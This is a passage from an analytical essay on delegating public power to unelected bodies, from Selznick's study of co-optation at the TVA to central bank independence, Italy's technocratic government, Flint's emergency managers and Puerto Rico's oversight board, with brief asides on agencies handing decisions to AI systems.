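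There was a reasonable case for buying less land, because the owners had so little protection. Facing South (1995) describes how the TVA chose the land, used its own appraisers and made a single offer that it would not negotiate. If the owner refused, the TVA could take possession immediately. Owners had no right to have a jury set the price, and three court-appointed commissioners heard disputes over valuation. At Norris, the first big reservoir, some owners did negotiate because the head land buyer was reluctant to use these powers. Buying a narrower strip exposed fewer families to this treatment, although that does not show that the agriculturists acted to protect them.

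The alliance also set the TVA against other federal agencies. The Soil Conservation Service worked through local districts that bypassed the county agents. The agriculturists helped keep the service out of the valley, so the TVA, which promoted local participation, was helping to obstruct another form of it. Districts formed more slowly there than in most of the country, and around 1950 the service and the TVA's side had still not agreed on how the service could take part.

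Selznick found similar hostility towards the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants. The Farm Bureau was fighting the agency nationally. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) recounts that at the end of 1941 a congressional committee under Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia proposed abolishing all of the agency's activities while keeping the main farm payments. Myrdal cited reports that the Farm Bureau, whose head was an Alabama planter, had pushed for much the same. Congress cut the agency's budget severely in 1942. The TVA's farm programme had allied it with the stronger side in this conflict, though the TVA did not cause the cut.

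Farm owners gained most within the valley. County agents tended to work with the more prosperous farmers, and a tenant growing a few acres of cotton on a yearly lease could hardly turn that land into pasture. Black farmers were more likely to be tenants, and they also faced the colour line in the extension service. Whayne, in *Black Farmers and the Agricultural Cooperative Extension Service*, traces it to the service's founding law, the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Southern senators who wanted to restrict Black extension work heavily influenced the act, which put the state land-grant colleges in charge of county agents. In Alabama this made Tuskegee, the best-known Black institution in the field, dependent on the white college.

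The TVA also dealt with the white colleges and left the Black ones out of its fertiliser programme, reasoning that each state should arrange its own extension work. Harcourt Morgan was unlikely to object. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes him as reluctant to support programmes for tenants, small landowners and Black people that might provoke large landowners and white racists.

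It is hard to say how much of this exclusion resulted from co-optation. *TVA and Black Americans: Planning for the Status Quo* (Grant, 1989) examines how the agency treated Black people as both employees and clients. The TVA did its own hiring and reserved the model town it built at Norris for white residents, so a farm service under its direct control might also have discriminated. But the agreement with the colleges made the exclusion harder to challenge, because the TVA could tell a Black farmer who complained that the matter belonged to the state.

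### Objections to Selznick

Selznick's evidence was stronger on attitudes than on results. He admitted that relying on interviews, gossip and working papers could lead to errors, but thought there was no other way to study how an organisation works on the inside. He also concentrated on agriculture, although electricity became the agency's main business. His findings are therefore weak evidence about the TVA as a whole.

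The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1955 that Selznick was too pessimistic because he looked for the pressures that defeat democratic aims and neglected those that help to achieve them. The criticism is partly fair, since one compromised programme cannot show that participation always ends this way.

Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* goes further and reinterprets the history. Selznick described an organisation adapting to its surroundings to survive. Colignon instead explains the TVA's early development by conflicts within the New Deal, networks of policy-makers and "ruthless domination", and his account gives more weight to who won those conflicts than to the agency's need to survive.

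Harcourt Morgan's position lends some support to the second reading. Roosevelt appointed him at the outset, so the colleges had an ally on the board before the TVA had any farm programme to protect. This makes it unclear whether the agency co-opted the colleges or the colleges captured part of the agency. The effect on a tenant farmer would have been much the same, but the remedy differs. Firmer political backing might help an agency that trades away its policy out of fear, but if one interest has held a board seat from the start, the fault is in the appointments.

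Hinings and colleagues think later scholars have cited the book for a few convenient ideas and missed how much it contains about power and vested interests.

### The case for the agency's record

The TVA's defenders can point out that it controlled floods and brought electricity to farms that private companies had not connected. In 2014 the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti compared its region with similar areas elsewhere and found that gains in farm employment faded after the federal subsidies ended, while manufacturing employment kept growing. This fits the view that the agency achieved more in electricity, where it held firm, than in agriculture, where it made concessions.

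Selznick recognised that the colleges and the Farm Bureau were useful allies against the TVA's opponents. Without them, the agency might have lost the power programme too. This argument can't be tested, but it is a serious one. It rests on output legitimacy, since it justifies the bargain with these allies by its results. The only reason it offers a tenant who went without help to accept the bargain is that other people benefited from it.

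Some evidence also suggests that local bodies grew stronger. Between 1934 and 1948, annual spending by the state resource agencies that worked with the TVA rose from $11 million to $59 million, and they came to depend less on its money and advice. Prices and state budgets rose everywhere in those years, so the TVA did not cause all of the increase.

A programme that works can also create supporters who later protect it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Caughey and Chatfield study this effect in the valley in *TVA Liberals*, beginning with John Sparkman, who represented a district in northern Alabama. Such support gives an agency a better claim to public consent but also makes the agency harder to abolish.

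Lilienthal's account of the TVA is a poor guide to why it succeeded. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* praises the rhetoric of his book *Democracy on the March* but finds that he presented self-serving compromises as visionary ideals. Local consent proved less secure than he suggested. American Heritage reported that by the 1970s, farmers, electricity customers and owners of strip-mined land across the region were in revolt against the agency, just as national reformers were rediscovering it as a model.

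Critics still make this complaint. Welton (2025) finds a "dearth of public process" in how the TVA plans its power supply, and argues that public power can succeed only with sustained democratic engagement. *TVA, Our Nation's Largest "Public" Utility Has The Least Public Planning Process* (2024), by the campaign group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, says that the board refused to hold a public hearing on its draft 2024 plan, so the group held its own. At many other utilities, independent regulators hear expert testimony before such a plan goes ahead.

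### Telling participation from co-optation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former federal official, ranked forms of public participation by how far citizens control the outcome, from manipulation at the bottom to full citizen control at the top. Control is the right place to start, but the TVA's colleges had plenty of it and were still a poor substitute for the valley's people. Several questions are needed:

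- Can participants block, amend or end the programme? The best evidence is a particular decision that changed because they objected. The farmers' associations could arrange deliveries, while the colleges' allies could reverse a land policy.
- Who chose the participants, and who can remove them? Farmers did not elect Harcourt Morgan or the college officials who staffed his department.
- Who bears the costs without having a seat? In the valley this included tenants, Black farmers and families whose land lay under the planned reservoirs.
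- Do participants enter before the main choices are made? A hearing on a finished plan can correct details but seldom changes its purpose.
- Is their influence on the record? If an agency publishes who asked for a change and why it agreed, a legislature or court can examine the bargain.
- Could the agency carry on if they withdrew? The TVA had no county agents of its own, so ending the arrangement would have meant building a field service from nothing.

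A power to block can do harm if a narrow group holds it permanently, as the Chilean right did. It is safer when the people affected can replace its holders and an elected body can publicly overrule them.

The same questions apply to the benefit agency that hands its decisions to an AI system. Suppose the agency sets up a panel of claimants who can comment on the wording of refusal letters but cannot suspend the system when it makes mistakes. That is formal co-optation, however often the panel meets. The vendor's engineers, who work inside the ministry and whom claimants might never be able to identify, may be able to change what counts as income. That would give them more power than the panel.

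## Central banks in Britain and the euro area

A central bank controls short-term interest rates, which affect what people pay on a mortgage or a business loan and, after a year or two, how fast prices rise. From the late 1980s, many elected governments handed this control to unelected experts. Governments wrote the central banks' new powers into laws and treaties, whereas the colleges' hold over the TVA had no basis in statute. Governments also made the transfer hard to undo, which economists had given them a reason to do.

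### Why ministers gave up interest rates

In the months before Britain's general election of May 1997, the Bank of England repeatedly advised the finance minister, Chancellor Kenneth Clarke, to raise interest rates, and he repeatedly refused. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England’s statutory monetary policy objectives*, use the episode to show that the chancellor then had the final say on interest rates. Clarke may have had good economic reasons for refusing, but nobody could rule out that the election had influenced him.

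Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a well-meaning government has this problem. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. The government can then reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, which makes labour cheaper in real terms. But workers can anticipate this, so they ask for higher wages at the start.

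Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument into a model of monetary policy in 1983. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that inflation of π% costs the country π²/2 points, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 points in extra jobs. If people expected inflation of πᵉ, then

cost = π²/2 − 4(π − πᵉ).

After the wage deals, expected inflation (πᵉ) can't change. The government's loss is then lowest at π = 4, where a little more inflation would do as much harm as good.

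| Inflation people expect | Cost if the government delivers 0% | Cost if the government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −8 (a gain) |
| 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does better by choosing 4%. People therefore expect 4%, and the country bears a loss of 8 from inflation that creates no extra jobs. A government that could bind itself to 0% would reduce the loss to zero. One way to do that is to give control of interest rates to someone who dislikes inflation more than ministers do, as Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985.

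Delegation only works if people believe it will last. Suppose they see a one-in-four chance that a minister will take the power back and choose 4% inflation. They will expect inflation of 1%, so if the bank holds it at zero, wages will be too high and the country will lose jobs, which the model counts as a loss of 4. The average loss over both outcomes is 2. More generally it is 8*q*, where *q* is the chance of a reversal, so the country gains less from delegating when ministers can easily take the power back.

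Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation merely relocates the problem, because a government that would break its promise about inflation might also break its promise to leave the bank alone. The usual answer is that changing a statute takes longer and attracts more attention than delaying a rate rise. This is true, but it means that delegation only makes the promise about inflation harder to break.

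The arithmetic doesn't require complete irreversibility either, since a small chance of reversal does little harm. Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that a government does best to keep an override but attach a penalty to using it. The penalty deters ministers in normal times, but they would accept it in a severe crisis. The bank knows this and gives way in a crisis before they act, so in her model the override affects policy without ministers ever using it.

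### The Bank of England's terms

The Treasury considered independence for the Bank of England four times between 1988 and 1993, and each proposal failed. Margaret Thatcher thought independence would look like an abdication by the Chancellor. Gordon Brown, Labour's new Chancellor, announced independence on 6 May 1997, days after the party won office. Labour's manifesto had promised to protect monetary policy from short-term political manipulation, but the party did not campaign on independence. According to Salib and Ghazaleh, Brown's adviser Ed Balls later said the party feared that opponents would use the plan to warn of higher interest rates. Voters therefore had little say in the choice, although Parliament debated it and passed the Bank of England Act 1998 within a year.

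Ministers kept control of the goal of monetary policy. The Act requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Chancellor must define price stability in a public letter at least once a year, and the current target is 2% inflation. *Models of Central Banking* (2022) treats this as a new model, in which the state owns the central bank and the government appoints its leaders, but the bank manages monetary policy independently.

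The nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate by majority vote. In the Bank of England's summary of the original Act, five members came from the Bank and the Chancellor appointed four more with relevant expertise. A Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote.

The committee publishes how each member voted, so members can't use the collective decision to avoid responsibility for their own votes. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the committee will do about it. Members also answer questions in public before the House of Commons Treasury Committee. These arrangements meet most of Bovens's definition of accountability, but the consequences are mild. No member lost their post over it when inflation passed 11% in October 2022.

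The yearly letter lets ministers redirect the Bank without ending the delegation. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, values it for "allowing for slow-motion learning as the regime is applied". Governments have used it to add aims such as energy security to the Bank's secondary objective, and some critics want Parliament to have more say in the letter. New Zealand has gone further and changed its central bank's objectives by statute, while leaving the bank in charge of interest rates. Its Labour government put employment on a par with price stability in 2019, and the next government reversed this in 2023.

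### The emergency power in section 19

Before 1998 the Treasury could direct the Bank whenever it thought the public interest required it. It gave up that power over monetary policy but kept a narrower one in section 19 of the Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). The Treasury may direct the Bank if it is satisfied that both the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. It must first consult the Governor but does not need the Governor's agreement.

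The Treasury gives the direction by a formal order, which can take effect immediately, and must then lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. While in force, it suspends the Bank's statutory objectives, so the Bank has no legal duty to keep prices stable.

These limits are strict but leave some gaps. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved, so an order made at the start of an election campaign could run for several extra weeks without a vote. The section also does not prevent the Treasury from making a new order when the three months end.

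The Act does not define "extreme". When members of Parliament pressed for examples in 1997, a Treasury minister said she did not think Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would have qualified, but an event like the Gulf War, with its effect on oil supplies, might. Judges would probably hesitate to overrule the Treasury, because the Act requires only that the Treasury be satisfied. Will Bateman, a legal scholar, pointed out in MNI's *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change* that no court has had to decide what the phrase means.

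The Treasury had never used the power by January 2025, when Salib and Ghazaleh published their history. They found no evidence that the Treasury considered using it in the 2007–08 financial crisis. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister, told Parliament that officials discussed emergency powers in March 2020, in case investors stopped lending to the government and the Bank had to buy its debt. The Chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended any such meetings.

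The Bank itself decided to buy large amounts of government debt that spring. It said it was pursuing price stability, but some investors suspected it of financing the government. In Lohmann's model, a bank that expects an override may act first, so the fact that nobody has used section 19 is weak evidence that it has had no influence.

### A mandate that only a treaty can change

Parliament could repeal the Bank of England's independence with an ordinary Act. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, gets its mandate from the European Union's (EU's) treaties. Brown's advisers borrowed much of their wording from those treaties, so the two banks have very similar objectives. But the ECB chooses its own inflation target, and no government or EU body can override it. Every member state has to ratify an amendment to the mandate, so one country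 could block a change that all the others wanted.

In the model, this brings *q* close to zero. It also leaves elected politicians almost no lawful way to correct the mandate if it turns out to be wrong. The European Parliament can question the ECB's president but cannot change the target or dismiss her.

Courts provide some control. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a large programme of bond purchases, deferring heavily to the ECB's economic judgement. Germany's Constitutional Court was less deferential. In May 2020 it ruled that the ECB had not shown it had properly weighed the programme's side effects. The ECB then released documents that satisfied the German parliament, and the policy stayed in place.

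### Italy from 2011 to 2013

In August 2011 investors were selling Italian government bonds, and the country's borrowing costs were rising quickly. Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, and Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy and Trichet's chosen successor, wrote privately to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi. They asked for a balanced budget a year earlier than planned, changes to pensions, easier dismissal of workers and the liberalisation of local public services. They wanted the government to act by decree, with parliament ratifying the measures by the end of September. Within days the ECB began buying Italian bonds.

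The letter did not make the purchases conditional on the reforms, but a government in Berlusconi's position could hardly ignore it. The ECB had no authority over Italian pensions or labour law. Italians learned what the ECB had asked for only when the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published the letter in late September. Selznick had found similar informal influence in the Tennessee Valley.

Berlusconi lost his majority and resigned in November. President Giorgio Napolitano asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner who had never stood for election, to form a government, and Monti chose a cabinet without party politicians. This was lawful because Italy's constitution does not require a prime minister to have won an election, and both chambers of parliament approved the government by very large majorities. Monti raised the pension age within weeks. In 2012 parliament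 added a balanced-budget rule to the constitution, by a majority large enough to rule out a referendum.

Borrowing costs fell at first, then rose again. They fell more lastingly after July 2012, when Draghi promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, so it is hard to say how much Monti's reforms achieved.

Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012. In the February 2013 election, Monti's centrist alliance won about a tenth of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, a new party hostile to the whole political class, won about a quarter. The result shows that parliament's approval in 2011 had not given Monti much support of his own among voters. It does not show that they objected to expert government as such, because they were also judging a recession and an unpopular property tax.

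Parliament could end Monti's government at any time, but the budget rule was much harder to remove because, like Pinochet's guarantees, it was in the constitution.

### The dispute over the EU's legitimacy deficit

Scholars had been arguing for years about whether the EU had enough democratic support for its powers. Giandomenico Majone thought critics were applying the wrong standard, because the EU was mainly a regulator that corrected market failures in ways that could benefit everyone. He thought voters would only politicise such work, and that the EU's legitimacy should come from expertise, clear mandates and fair procedures. But he thought decisions that take from one group to give to another needed majority support.

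Andrew Moravcsik argued that the EU was already under democratic control, because elected national governments negotiated its treaties and approved its main laws. National democracies also keep central banking and court judgments away from elections. National governments kept control of the matters voters cared about most, such as taxes and pensions.

Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to both in 2006. They pointed out that many EU policies create losers as well as winners, and argued that people work out what they want from government partly by hearing rival politicians argue about it. No European election offered voters a choice between rival leaders with rival programmes, so nobody could know whether EU policy matched what an informed public would choose.

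The Italian letter is a problem for both defences of the EU. By Majone's test, decisions about pensions and dismissals needed a majority because they redistribute. Moravcsik could say that the Italian parliament voted for the reforms, but it did so while the country depended on ECB purchases. The claim that national governments kept control of pensions had become much less convincing.

Scharpf had accepted that output legitimacy could justify some of the EU's powers, but after 2010 he argued that the euro was failing on this ground too. One interest rate could not suit both Germany and Spain, and countries that could no longer devalue their currency had to cut wages and spending instead. People in those countries got bad results from policies they could not vote on. This is a stronger objection than the one Follesdal and Hix made, because it does not depend on how well elections reveal what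 people want.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker spent more than thirty years at the Bank of England before writing *Unelected Power* (2018), which sets out when a democracy should delegate to an independent agency. His main conditions are:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it.
- The public's preferences about the goal are settled.
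- Politicians would find it hard to keep a promise about the goal themselves.
- There is good reason to think that the agency's instruments work.
- The agency does not have to make large choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency, a condition that Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts could hold if the delegate far outmatched its overseers.

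Tucker wrote that passing a law is not enough, and that "embedded, stable preferences, generated by experience and shaped through debate, are also needed". Officials at the Bank had reached a similar view before 1997. Sir George Blunden, a deputy governor, thought a central bank should be responsible for the currency only if society generally wanted stable prices.

Setting an interest rate to meet an inflation target satisfies these conditions fairly well. Buying government bonds on a large scale satisfies them less well, because it raises the price of assets that richer people tend to own and lowers the government's borrowing costs. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the Bank of England had not published enough detail for Parliament and the public to hold it to account for its purchases.

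The condition about keeping promises limits where the argument for central banks applies. A benefit agency that hands claims to an AI system may gain speed or consistency, but it is not trying to convince anyone that it will resist a future temptation. Making that delegation hard to reverse would bring the drawbacks of commitment without the advantage that justifies them for interest rates.

### Inflation and public trust

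Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank, because financiers lobby for them. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation, and that how often governments replaced the governor was a better one. This suggests that legal independence has little effect if ministers ignore the law.

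Britain in 1997 is a cleaner test, because the announcement surprised almost everyone. Judging by the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, investors soon expected lower inflation, as the theory predicts. But this shows only that they believed the commitment.

Trust has depended more on events. In the EU's regular opinion surveys, trust in the ECB fell sharply during the euro crisis, especially in the countries with the worst recessions. In the Bank of England's survey, people dissatisfied with its work came to outnumber the satisfied in 2022, as inflation soared. The Bank kept its independence anyway. Politicians of the left and right have suggested changing its mandate, but governments of both main parties have continued to endorse its control of interest rates. Support from elected politicians can sustain an institution through a period of poor results.

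### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

The US Federal Reserve lies between the British and European arrangements. Congress can rewrite its mandate by ordinary statute, but the president cannot override its decisions. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. In August 2025 he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Cook denies the allegations, and prosecutors have not charged her. Rugaber (2026) noted in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that no president had fired a governor before.

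On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that courts can review the removal. The majority did not fully define "cause", but said the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the alleged fraud was sufficient cause.

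On the same day, the court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve because the early United States had also kept its national banks at a distance from politicians. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. According to Jones Day (2026), the court limited the exception by saying that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

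Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that any change to the Federal Reserve's independence "must come from Congress, not the courts", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This makes the delegation about as hard to reverse as the theory recommends. Elected politicians can end it, but only openly and by statute, and a president cannot end it alone by finding fault with individual governors.

A US president who objects to the level of interest rates has no lawful way to change it directly, so the pressure falls on the people who set it. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that if Trump removed Cook, he could appoint her successor and gain a majority on the board. A British Chancellor in the same position could use section 19, but would have to claim an emergency and win a vote in both Houses. The government would be pursuing its aim more openly,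 and its intervention would end after three months, whereas a new Fed governor might serve for years.

A footnote in the ruling left Trump free to try again to dismiss Cook, with proper notice. In October 2026 the White House set up a three-member committee of inquiry, which includes his chief economic adviser, to recommend whether there is cause to do so. In November Cook declined to appear before it, and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has threatened to hold the December hearing without her. If it then dismisses her, the courts will have to decide whether a hearing before the president's own appointees is enough.

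## Appointed managers in Flint and Puerto Rico

An appointed manager can take over most of a government, a much broader power than a central bank's control of one policy instrument. Several US states appoint managers to run cities that cannot pay their bills, and in 2016 Congress gave a board similar powers over Puerto Rico, a US territory of about three million people. Lawmakers defended both as temporary measures. Managers ran Flint, Michigan, for about three and a half years, and the harm from their choice of water supply lasted long after they left. Puerto Rico's board has been in place for ten years and decides when its work is finished.

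### Michigan's emergency manager law

Michigan has had a law on insolvent local governments since 1988. The Michigan Legislature's *Local government and school district fiscal accountability act* (2011) made that law much stronger. It allowed a manager appointed by the governor to do almost anything the mayor and council could do, and also to cancel union contracts. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2012 about 53% of voters rejected the 2011 act.

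The legislature passed a replacement law 37 days later, according to Eclectablog, a partisan blog that opposed it. MichiganVotes' *2011 Senate Bill 865 / 2012 Public Act 436* lists the four procedures the law offered an insolvent city: an agreement with the state, mediation, bankruptcy or a manager. The manager's powers changed little. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012), a manager acts "for and in the place and stead of the governing body" and can rewrite the budget regardless of the city's charter.

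The replacement law set aside money to pay managers and consultants. Michigan's constitution does not allow a referendum on a law that appropriates money for state institutions, so opponents could not force another referendum. They could still propose a law of their own, but that took more signatures. Supporters could reasonably argue that the new choices met some of the voters' objections and that the state needed a way to deal with cities that were still insolvent, but they did not have to persuade the voters. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the Act, reasoning that the US Constitution gives residents no right to elect their local lawmakers. The managers therefore had legal authority but very little input legitimacy.

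One new clause let a council remove a manager by a two-thirds vote after the manager had served 18 months. Flint had four managers in the two years after the Act took effect, and none served that long.

### Flint's water from 2014 to 2015

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit for almost fifty years. In March 2013 its council voted to join a new regional pipeline to the lake, which was expected to cost less but would take years to build. In the meantime, managers decided to use the Flint River and the city's old treatment plant, expecting to save about $5 million. The council had not voted on using the river, though the managers' defenders later cited its pipeline vote. A state task force concluded that emergency managers had chosen the river, according to MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016).

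The city switched to river water on 25 April 2014. *An Intercategorical Ecology of Lead Exposure* explains that this water was more corrosive than Detroit's and that the plant treated it incorrectly. The state's environmental department had not required the plant to add a corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that maintains a protective layer inside pipes. The layer broke down, and lead from old pipes entered the water.

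Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, and about rashes. The city issued several notices that summer telling them to boil the water because of bacteria. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded metal parts. In January 2015 the city admitted that disinfection by-products had exceeded the federal limit. Detroit offered to reconnect Flint without a fee, but the manager declined.

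On 23 March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water. It could not overrule Gerald Ambrose, the manager at the time, who called the vote incomprehensible. He said Detroit's water was no safer and would cost more than $12 million a year.

Ambrose left at the end of April 2015, when the governor, Rick Snyder, declared the financial emergency over. Elected officials had most of their formal powers back, but the council still could not change the water supply. The state had lent Flint $7 million to clear its deficit, on condition that the city did not go back to Detroit's water without the state's approval. Managers had also sold a section of the pipeline that used to bring that water into the city.

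In September 2015 researchers from Virginia Tech reported high levels of lead in Flint's tap water, and local doctors reported more lead in children's blood. State officials accepted the findings at the start of October. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October, nearly seven months after the council's vote.

The manager law explains the delay in leaving the river better than it explains the original switch. An elected council under the same financial pressure might also have chosen the river, and the state's mistake about corrosion would then have done the same damage. But by March 2015 the council wanted to stop using the river, and first the manager's authority and then the terms of the loan prevented it.

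### The evidence on lead and Legionnaires' disease

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician in Flint, and her colleagues compared blood tests of children under five from January to mid-September 2013, before the switch, with tests from the same months of 2015, after it. They matched the months because children's lead levels tend to rise in summer. Among almost 1,500 Flint children, the share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, then the federal reference level, rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, it rose from 4.0% to 10.6%. The share did not change significantly among children outside the city, whose water had stayed the same, so a regional cause is unlikely.

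Later researchers disputed how much harm this rise implied. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that, in a different set of tests, the share of Flint children under six at or above the same level fell from 5.42% in 2011 to 1.85% in 2019, despite a rise in the summer of 2014. By this measure, the switch briefly interrupted a long improvement. The paper is about whether a nocebo effect, in which people do worse because they expect to, contributed to the later growth in special education enrollment. In *Children’s Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)*, Laidlaw, Filippelli and colleagues (2016) drew attention to seasonal variation and to lead in soil. Seasonal variation cannot easily explain Hanna-Attisha's result, since her team compared the same months.

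Hanna-Attisha and her co-authors think routine blood tests are a poor measure of lead from water. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)* that lead does not stay in the blood for long and that doctors test children at particular ages, so a test can miss a baby's exposure to lead from formula made with tap water. They plan to measure lead in baby teeth, which may show how much lead these children took in. It will be harder to establish how much the lead affected their learning.

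The state also counted about 90 cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, in the surrounding county in 2014 and 2015, including 12 deaths. Some researchers attribute the outbreak to low levels of chlorine in the river water, but many of the patients had been in the same hospital, so its plumbing may have contributed. Officials knew about the outbreak by early 2015 but did not announce it until January 2016.

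### Who answered for the managers' decisions

Snyder appointed the five-member task force himself, and it severely criticised his administration. It placed the causes "primarily at the feet of the state" (Torrence, *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Issues Final Report on Flint Water Crisis*, 2016). It blamed the environmental department in particular, but also the managers' misjudgements. The governor's office had relied on wrong information from two state departments despite months of complaints, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016).

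The task force also criticised the manager law for removing checks and balances. *Task Force Slams Flint Crisis, Demands Review Of Emergency Manager Law* (Egan and Dolan, 2016) reported that the task force wanted Snyder to consider alternatives that would keep local elected officials more involved. A council with the power to delay or appeal against Ambrose's refusal would have been such a check.

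*State 'fundamentally accountable' for Flint water crisis, report says* (Barajas, 2016) quotes the task force in its headline. Accountability in Bovens's sense, though, also requires that the officials responsible face possible consequences, and Flint's record on this is poor. Flint's voters could not dismiss a manager. Prosecutors charged Snyder, two former managers and several other officials, but in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the procedure behind the indictments was invalid. The state ended the prosecutions in 2023 without bringing any senior official to trial.

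The loss of local elections fell mainly on Black residents. Shawna Lee and colleagues calculated in 2016 that 51% of Michigan's Black residents had lived in a city under an emergency manager at some point between 2008 and 2013, compared with 2.4% of white residents. Detroit accounts for most of the difference, because about two-fifths of the state's Black population lived there. The law selects cities by their finances, as its supporters can point out, but a financial test could still produce this racial pattern because white residents and employers had moved out over decades and taken much of the tax base with them.

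### Compensation and new pipes

In November 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million, most of it for people who were children during Flint's water crisis. The state's share is $600 million, more than a hundred times what the managers had expected to save by using the Flint River. Claimants were still waiting for their first payments in early 2025.

In a 2017 legal settlement, the city and state agreed to replace Flint's lead pipes by 2020, but it was July 2025 before the state told the court that contractors had finished, having replaced almost 11,000 pipes. A state-appointed board continued to review the city's main financial decisions until 2018, so the council did not regain full power until three years after the manager left.

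### How Puerto Rico's board controls a budget

By 2016 Puerto Rico's government had more than $70 billion in public debt and $40 billion in unfunded pensions. As a territory, it could not use ordinary bankruptcy. The U.S. Congress's *Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act* (2016), known as PROMESA, gave it a similar court procedure and put its finances under a Financial Oversight and Management Board.

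The president appoints the board's seven voting members and normally chooses six from lists that congressional leaders supply. Only one member has to live or work mainly in Puerto Rico. The governor attends without a vote. Puerto Ricans on the island do not vote for president and have no voting member of Congress, so they cannot vote out the politicians who choose the board.

The Act lets the governor and legislature draft a budget, but the board has the last word:

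1. The board sets a timetable, forecasts revenue and certifies a fiscal plan that covers at least five years.
2. The governor proposes a budget. The board decides "in its sole discretion" whether it fits the plan, and sends it back if it does not.
3. The legislature adopts a budget, which the board checks in the same way.
4. If they have not produced a budget that fits the plan by the start of the financial year, the board's own version takes effect. The Act treats the governor and legislature as having approved it.

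The board can cut spending during the year if the government departs from the budget. It can stop the enforcement of laws that conflict with the plan, and the government cannot borrow without its approval. Puerto Rico has to pay the board's expenses, but neither the governor nor the legislature may supervise it.

The Financial Oversight and Management Board was still using Step 4 in June 2026. The governor and legislature disagreed over the conditions for spending money on municipal roads, so the board certified its own revised budget for the financial year about to end. Its *FOMB Statement* said the amount of spending was not the issue. The board had become the arbiter of a dispute between elected politicians that they would ordinarily settle themselves.

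### Exit conditions that have not brought an exit

PROMESA ends the board once Puerto Rico has adequate access to credit at reasonable interest rates and has balanced its budget for at least four consecutive years. The board itself certifies that the government has met these conditions. The Act bars federal district courts from reviewing the board's certifications, which probably leaves little room to challenge a refusal to certify.

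The budget condition depends on an accounting standard called modified accrual, which counts spending when the government incurs an obligation, even if it has not yet paid. Suppose a government collects $100 million and pays out $100 million, but has also received $20 million of supplies that it has not paid for. Its budget balances on a cash basis but shows a $20 million deficit under modified accrual. There is a good reason for the rule, because it stops a government from balancing its budget by delaying payment.

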